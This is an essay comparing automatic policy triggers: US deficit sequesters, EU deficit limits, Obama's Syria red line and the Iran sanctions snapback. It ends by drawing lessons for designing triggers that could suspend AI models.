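In most years, the law allowed the estimated deficit to exceed the target by up to $10 billion. The estimate for 1989 was only half a billion dollars below the level that would have triggered cuts, and the actual deficit was about $7 billion above that level. The law also measured the deficit at a single moment, so politicians could improve the figure by selling assets or delaying payments. For 1990, the president ordered $16.1 billion in cuts, which Congress then reduced to about $4.6 billion. The reduced cuts and other savings were supposed to bring the estimate below $110 billion. A few weeks later, when the estimate could no longer affect the automatic cuts, the president's budget office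 raised it to $122 billion, which was still nearly $100 billion too low.

The threat did sometimes work as Gramm intended. In October 1987, Reagan ordered cuts that would have saved $20 billion over the year. A month later he and congressional leaders reached a budget deal, and the laws that carried it out cancelled the cuts and saved about $34 billion that year. The threat wasn't the only pressure on both sides, though, because the stock market had crashed the day before Reagan's order.

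By 1990 the deficit was so far above the target that the law would have required cutting the affected defence programmes by about 35 percent and the others by about 32 percent. Those cuts were too large for anyone to carry out. President George H. W. Bush and Congress agreed instead to reduce deficits by about $500 billion over five years, and they replaced the targets with a different kind of trigger. Congress now had to keep annual spending below fixed caps and offset the cost of any new tax cut or benefit. Only Congress could break these rules, whereas a recession alone could push the deficit above the old targets.

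This worked better for a while. Over the next decade only two small sequesters occurred, both by accident. Then in 2000 Congress faced two larger ones, of $6.8 billion and $10.5 billion, and passed laws to prevent both. In 2002 it prevented another by resetting the running total of unpaid-for measures to zero.

### The cuts that began in 2013

Congress tried again in August 2011, during a dispute over the limit on federal borrowing. Under the Budget Control Act, a committee with six members from each party had until that autumn to agree on at least $1.2 trillion in savings over ten years. If it failed, automatic cuts would begin in January 2013, again split between defence and other programmes. Each party was supposed to prefer a deal to cuts in the programmes it favoured.

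After the committee failed, Congress postponed the cuts by two months, and on March 1, 2013, Obama ordered cuts of about $85 billion for that year. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Origins of the Sequester*, the only significant earlier sequester was in 1986.

Both parties disliked these cuts, but undoing them required a new law. Republicans controlled the House, Democrats controlled the Senate and the White House, and the two parties disagreed about what should replace the cuts, so the cuts stayed in force.

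Where the parties did agree, the cuts didn't last. In April, the aviation agency put air traffic controllers on unpaid leave, which delayed flights across the country. Within about a week, Congress let the agency move money from elsewhere to bring the controllers back. Programmes where the cuts had less visible effects had to wait. In December, Congress restored about $63 billion of planned spending over the next two years, and three later laws raised the caps again.

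### Europe's deficit limits

The European Union's Stability and Growth Pact had a simpler trigger. Member countries had to keep their annual deficits within 3 percent of GDP and their debts within 60 percent. When a country exceeded the deficit limit, the European Commission wrote a report, a committee of officials gave an opinion, and the Commission recommended action to the national finance ministers, meeting as the Council. The ministers made each decision and could eventually fine a country using the euro if it kept failing to comply.

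Germany and France both exceeded the limit in 2002. *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact* dates the Commission's report on Germany to November 2002 and the one on France to April 2003. By November 2003, the Commission wanted the ministers to give both countries formal notice to reduce their deficits, the last step before sanctions.

On November 25, the Commission's proposal failed to win the necessary majority among the ministers, according to Mondaq's *ECJ Overturns Council Suspension of Deficit Proceedings Against Germany and France*. Neither Germany nor France could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's. The ministers welcomed the two countries' public promises to cut their deficits below 3 percent in 2005 and suspended the proceedings.

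Nobody seriously disputed the figures. The limit was about as precise as a trigger can be, but the response depended on a vote by politicians who might one day need the same leniency themselves.

The Commission sued, and the European Court of Justice annulled the suspension because the ministers had invented a procedure that the rules didn't provide for and had changed their earlier recommendations (*Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04*, 2004). But the court would not annul the failure to give notice, since the ministers had taken no decision that it could strike down. King (2004), in *Commission go-slow over budget deficits*, concluded that the ruling appeared to leave the ministers free to ignore the Commission's recommendations. They could apparently have achieved much the same result as the unlawful suspension by taking no decision at all.

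Barthelemy (2004), in *Court Annuls EU Ministers' Deficit Decision*, reported that the Commission's president thought the ruling confirmed the role of the Stability and Growth Pact, while Germany welcomed the flexibility it saw in the ruling. Neither Germany nor France ever paid a fine, and in 2005 governments loosened the pact.

After the euro crisis, the EU reversed its voting rule for budget fines. From 2011, a fine recommended by the Commission took effect unless a large majority of ministers voted against it within ten days. The first big test came in 2016, when ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits. The Commission then had to recommend a fine, and it recommended zero. Because the new rule made a fine harder for ministers to block, it also gave the Commission more reason not to propose one.

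### Obama's red line in Syria

On August 20, 2012, a reporter asked Obama whether he might use the military to secure Syria's chemical weapons. The Atlantic Council reprinted his reply, in which he said the red line was "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" and that crossing it "would change my calculus".

Obama didn't specify how many weapons counted as "a whole bunch", or what he would do after changing his calculus. The following April, as evidence of small attacks accumulated, a reporter asked whether confirmed use would mean military action. The Los Angeles Times' *Obama's 'red line' on Syria grows softer* (2013) quoted his answer that "we would have to rethink the range of options". In June, the administration concluded that Syrian forces had used the nerve agent sarin several times on a small scale, and responded by sending more help to the rebels.

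On August 21, 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs near Damascus. The US government estimated that more than 1,400 people died, though other estimates were much lower. The attack clearly crossed the red line Obama had set a year earlier, when he warned against "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized." American ships prepared to fire missiles, but Britain's Parliament voted against taking part, and on August 31 Obama announced that he would ask Congress for approval first.

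Obama had little support for a strike on Syria. At a summit in Russia a few days later, he acknowledged the public's opposition, according to Time's *Obama Admits Public Opposition To Syria Strike (Transcript)*. He had also begun to describe the commitment differently, pointing to the treaty that bans chemical weapons. "I didn't set a red line; the world set a red line," he said, in remarks carried by Outlook India. The military analyst Anthony Cordesman told McClatchy that this was political "spin".

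Congress never held a final vote on authorizing force against Syria. On September 14, 2013, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and by June 2014 about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals had left the country.

Many people regard Obama's warning as a failed threat. It did not prevent the attack, and he did not carry out the strike he had prepared. Syrian forces later used chlorine as a weapon, and in April 2017 they killed more than 80 people with sarin in Khan Shaykhun. The government had therefore either hidden some of its sarin or made more.

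One reason to think the pressure worked is that Syria had refused for decades to join the treaty and joined only when American missiles were ready to launch. A strike probably couldn't have removed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, since bombing the stores might have released them. If Obama's aim was to keep these weapons from being used or falling into the wrong hands, the agreement achieved more than a few days of bombing was likely to.

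Both readings are partly true because Obama was trying to do two different things. His 2012 warning was meant to deter a chemical attack, and it failed. His threat in September 2013 was meant to make Syria give up its chemical weapons, and it mostly worked, although Russia's wish to prevent a strike on its ally must have helped. A commitment that named the response in advance might have deterred the attack, or it might have forced Obama into a strike and left the weapons in Syria.

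The response also depended on who was president. Three days after the attack on Khan Shaykhun, President Donald Trump ordered a missile strike on a Syrian air base without asking Congress.

### Sanctions that returned without a vote

The Iran deal of 2015 limited the country's nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. If Iran broke its promises, the UN Security Council would normally have had to vote to bring the sanctions back, and Russia or China could have vetoed that. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) avoids this problem by putting the opposite question to a vote:

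1. Any country in the deal may notify the Council of what it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" by another.
2. Within 30 days, the Council must vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president has to.
3. If the Council does not adopt the resolution, the old sanctions return after the thirtieth day.
4. The country that complained can stop the process by reporting that the problem has been resolved.

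The resolution to keep sanctions lifted needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. The United States, Britain or France could therefore restore the sanctions alone, even if the other fourteen members objected. The United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) records that the Council adopted this arrangement unanimously, so Russia and China voted to give up their vetoes on restoring sanctions.

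Snapback is automatic only after somebody starts it. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019, a year after the United States had left the deal. Rubio (2025), in *The United States Welcomes The Initiation Of Snapback*, pointed out that Britain, France and Germany could have acted at any time since then. They chose to negotiate for six years. (The United States tried to start the process itself in 2020, but nearly all the other Council members replied that it had given up that right by leaving.)

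The Europeans finally acted because the power was about to expire. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) notes that the resolution was due to end on October 18, 2025. On August 28, the three governments notified the Council. They also offered to extend the resolution if Iran cooperated with nuclear inspectors again, addressed concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations. Iran did not meet these conditions.

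On September 19, four Security Council members voted to keep the sanctions on Iran lifted, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later, the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to allow another six months for talks (RFE/RL, 2025). The sanctions returned on September 27.

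Russia and China called the process illegal. China argued that the United States had caused the crisis by leaving the deal, which left Iran no choice but to reduce its compliance. Russia's UN mission invoked the "clean hands" doctrine, under which a party that breaks an agreement can't use the agreement's remedies. Britain replied that the resolution required only a notification from a country in the deal that believed there had been a serious breach. The resolution's text supports Britain, since it doesn't require a finding by inspectors or a court. But when a trigger depends only on one side's belief, the other side can easily call it illegitimate, even if that belief is legally sufficient.

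Enforcing the sanctions then required new Council decisions, which permanent members could still veto. The sanctions were supposed to revive a committee of Council members and a panel of experts to report violations. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes how the dispute kept the Council from agreeing on who would chair its committees. The secretary-general proposed experts for the panel, but the Council never approved them. Unlike the committee, the panel had a fixed term, so the Council had to renew it after a year, as The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* explained. On September 17, 2026, eleven members voted to renew it, but Russia and China vetoed the resolution, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The sanctions remain in force, but the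 panel never started work.

The sanctions also did not settle the dispute over Iran's nuclear program. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors could no longer verify what had happened to about 441 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The war that began in February 2026 had lasted more than six months by the time of the veto.

### How the designs compare

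| Commitment | Who declared the trigger | What happened if nobody acted | Who bore most of the cost | What it took to stop the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US deficit targets | The Comptroller General, then the president's budget office | Spending cuts | Programmes without an exemption | A new law |
| EU deficit limits in 2003 | Finance ministers, advised by the Commission | Nothing | The country over the limit | Enough ministers to deny the Commission a majority |
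| Red line in Syria | The president | Nothing | Syria, and US forces if the conflict spread | The president's own decision |
| Iran snapback | Any country in the deal | Sanctions returned | Iran and its trading partners | Nine votes and no veto |

Having a response take effect unless members vote to stop it does seem to help, and Iran offers the clearest evidence. In September 2025, nine of the fifteen Security Council members opposed keeping sanctions lifted, and the deadlock brought the sanctions back. If the same nine had instead needed to pass a resolution imposing sanctions, they would have had just enough votes, but Russia and China could have vetoed it. A year later, when the countries and the subject were largely the same, a veto blocked the panel of experts even though it had more support, and the monitoring ended.

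But this kind of rule works only if someone who wants the response can block its repeal. Three permanent members of the Security Council wanted sanctions on Iran, and any one of them could block relief. By contrast, the members of Congress who would have had to defend the automatic cuts in 1987 and 1990 would also have faced angry voters over them. They could repeal the cuts once they agreed on an alternative, and they usually did. If a law automatically suspended a popular AI model, legislators would face similar pressure to repeal it once the model's users complained.

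What officials stand to lose by declaring a trigger also matters. The Europeans had fairly little to lose from sanctions on Iran because they already did little business there, but they still waited six years. A minister who voted to punish France risked a quarrel with a powerful neighbour. The Comptroller General had little to lose from an honest report, but the Supreme Court removed him from the process, and the official who replaced him worked for the president whose budget was at stake.

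A treaty that copied snapback for AI would also have to make enforcement automatic. Governments could appoint inspectors before any dispute, pay them from a fund that no single member could freeze, and give them a mandate that continued until a vote ended it. Otherwise a finding could formally suspend a model while nobody had permission to check whether it was still running.

### What four cases can't prove

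These cases don't show how often advance commitments work. The trigger was reached in all of them, and they are famous partly because something went wrong. Threats that work tend to attract much less attention, and there may be many budget rules and military warnings that people obeyed.

The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one design. Snapback had a reversed default, but it also placed most of the burden on a country with no vote in the Council. The European pact had neither feature in 2003, so comparing the two can't show how much the default contributed. The votes on Iran in 2025 and 2026 make a better comparison, but they are only one pair, and a war took place between them.

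Success is also hard to define. The American cuts of 2013 took effect as promised, although their designers had hoped they never would. Sanctions on Iran returned on schedule without solving the problem they were meant to solve. Obama did not carry out his threat against Syria but still got most of its declared chemicals removed. Ranking these cases by whether the promised response followed gives a quite different order from ranking them by results.

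### Where AI differs

Governments measure deficits routinely, using methods statisticians have agreed on for decades. Even so, the American deficit estimate for 1990 was wrong by more than $100 billion. Nobody measures dangerous AI capabilities nearly as regularly, the tests change from year to year, and the developer usually runs them. In this respect, an AI trigger is closer to one based on Iran's uranium, which inspectors could track only while Iran let them in.

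The institutions in these cases also had more time than they would have with a fast-spreading AI agent. Europe's finance ministers decided Germany's case a year after the Commission's first report. Snapback took 30 days, and the agreement on Syria's weapons came 24 days after the attack on Ghouta.

A government that misses a deficit target can borrow less the following year, and Congress missed its targets five years in a row without catastrophe. So it was fairly safe for Congress to set a target, see how people got around it and write a better rule in 1990. Lawmakers can learn the same way from small AI incidents, but not from the release of a dangerous model's weights, which can't be undone.
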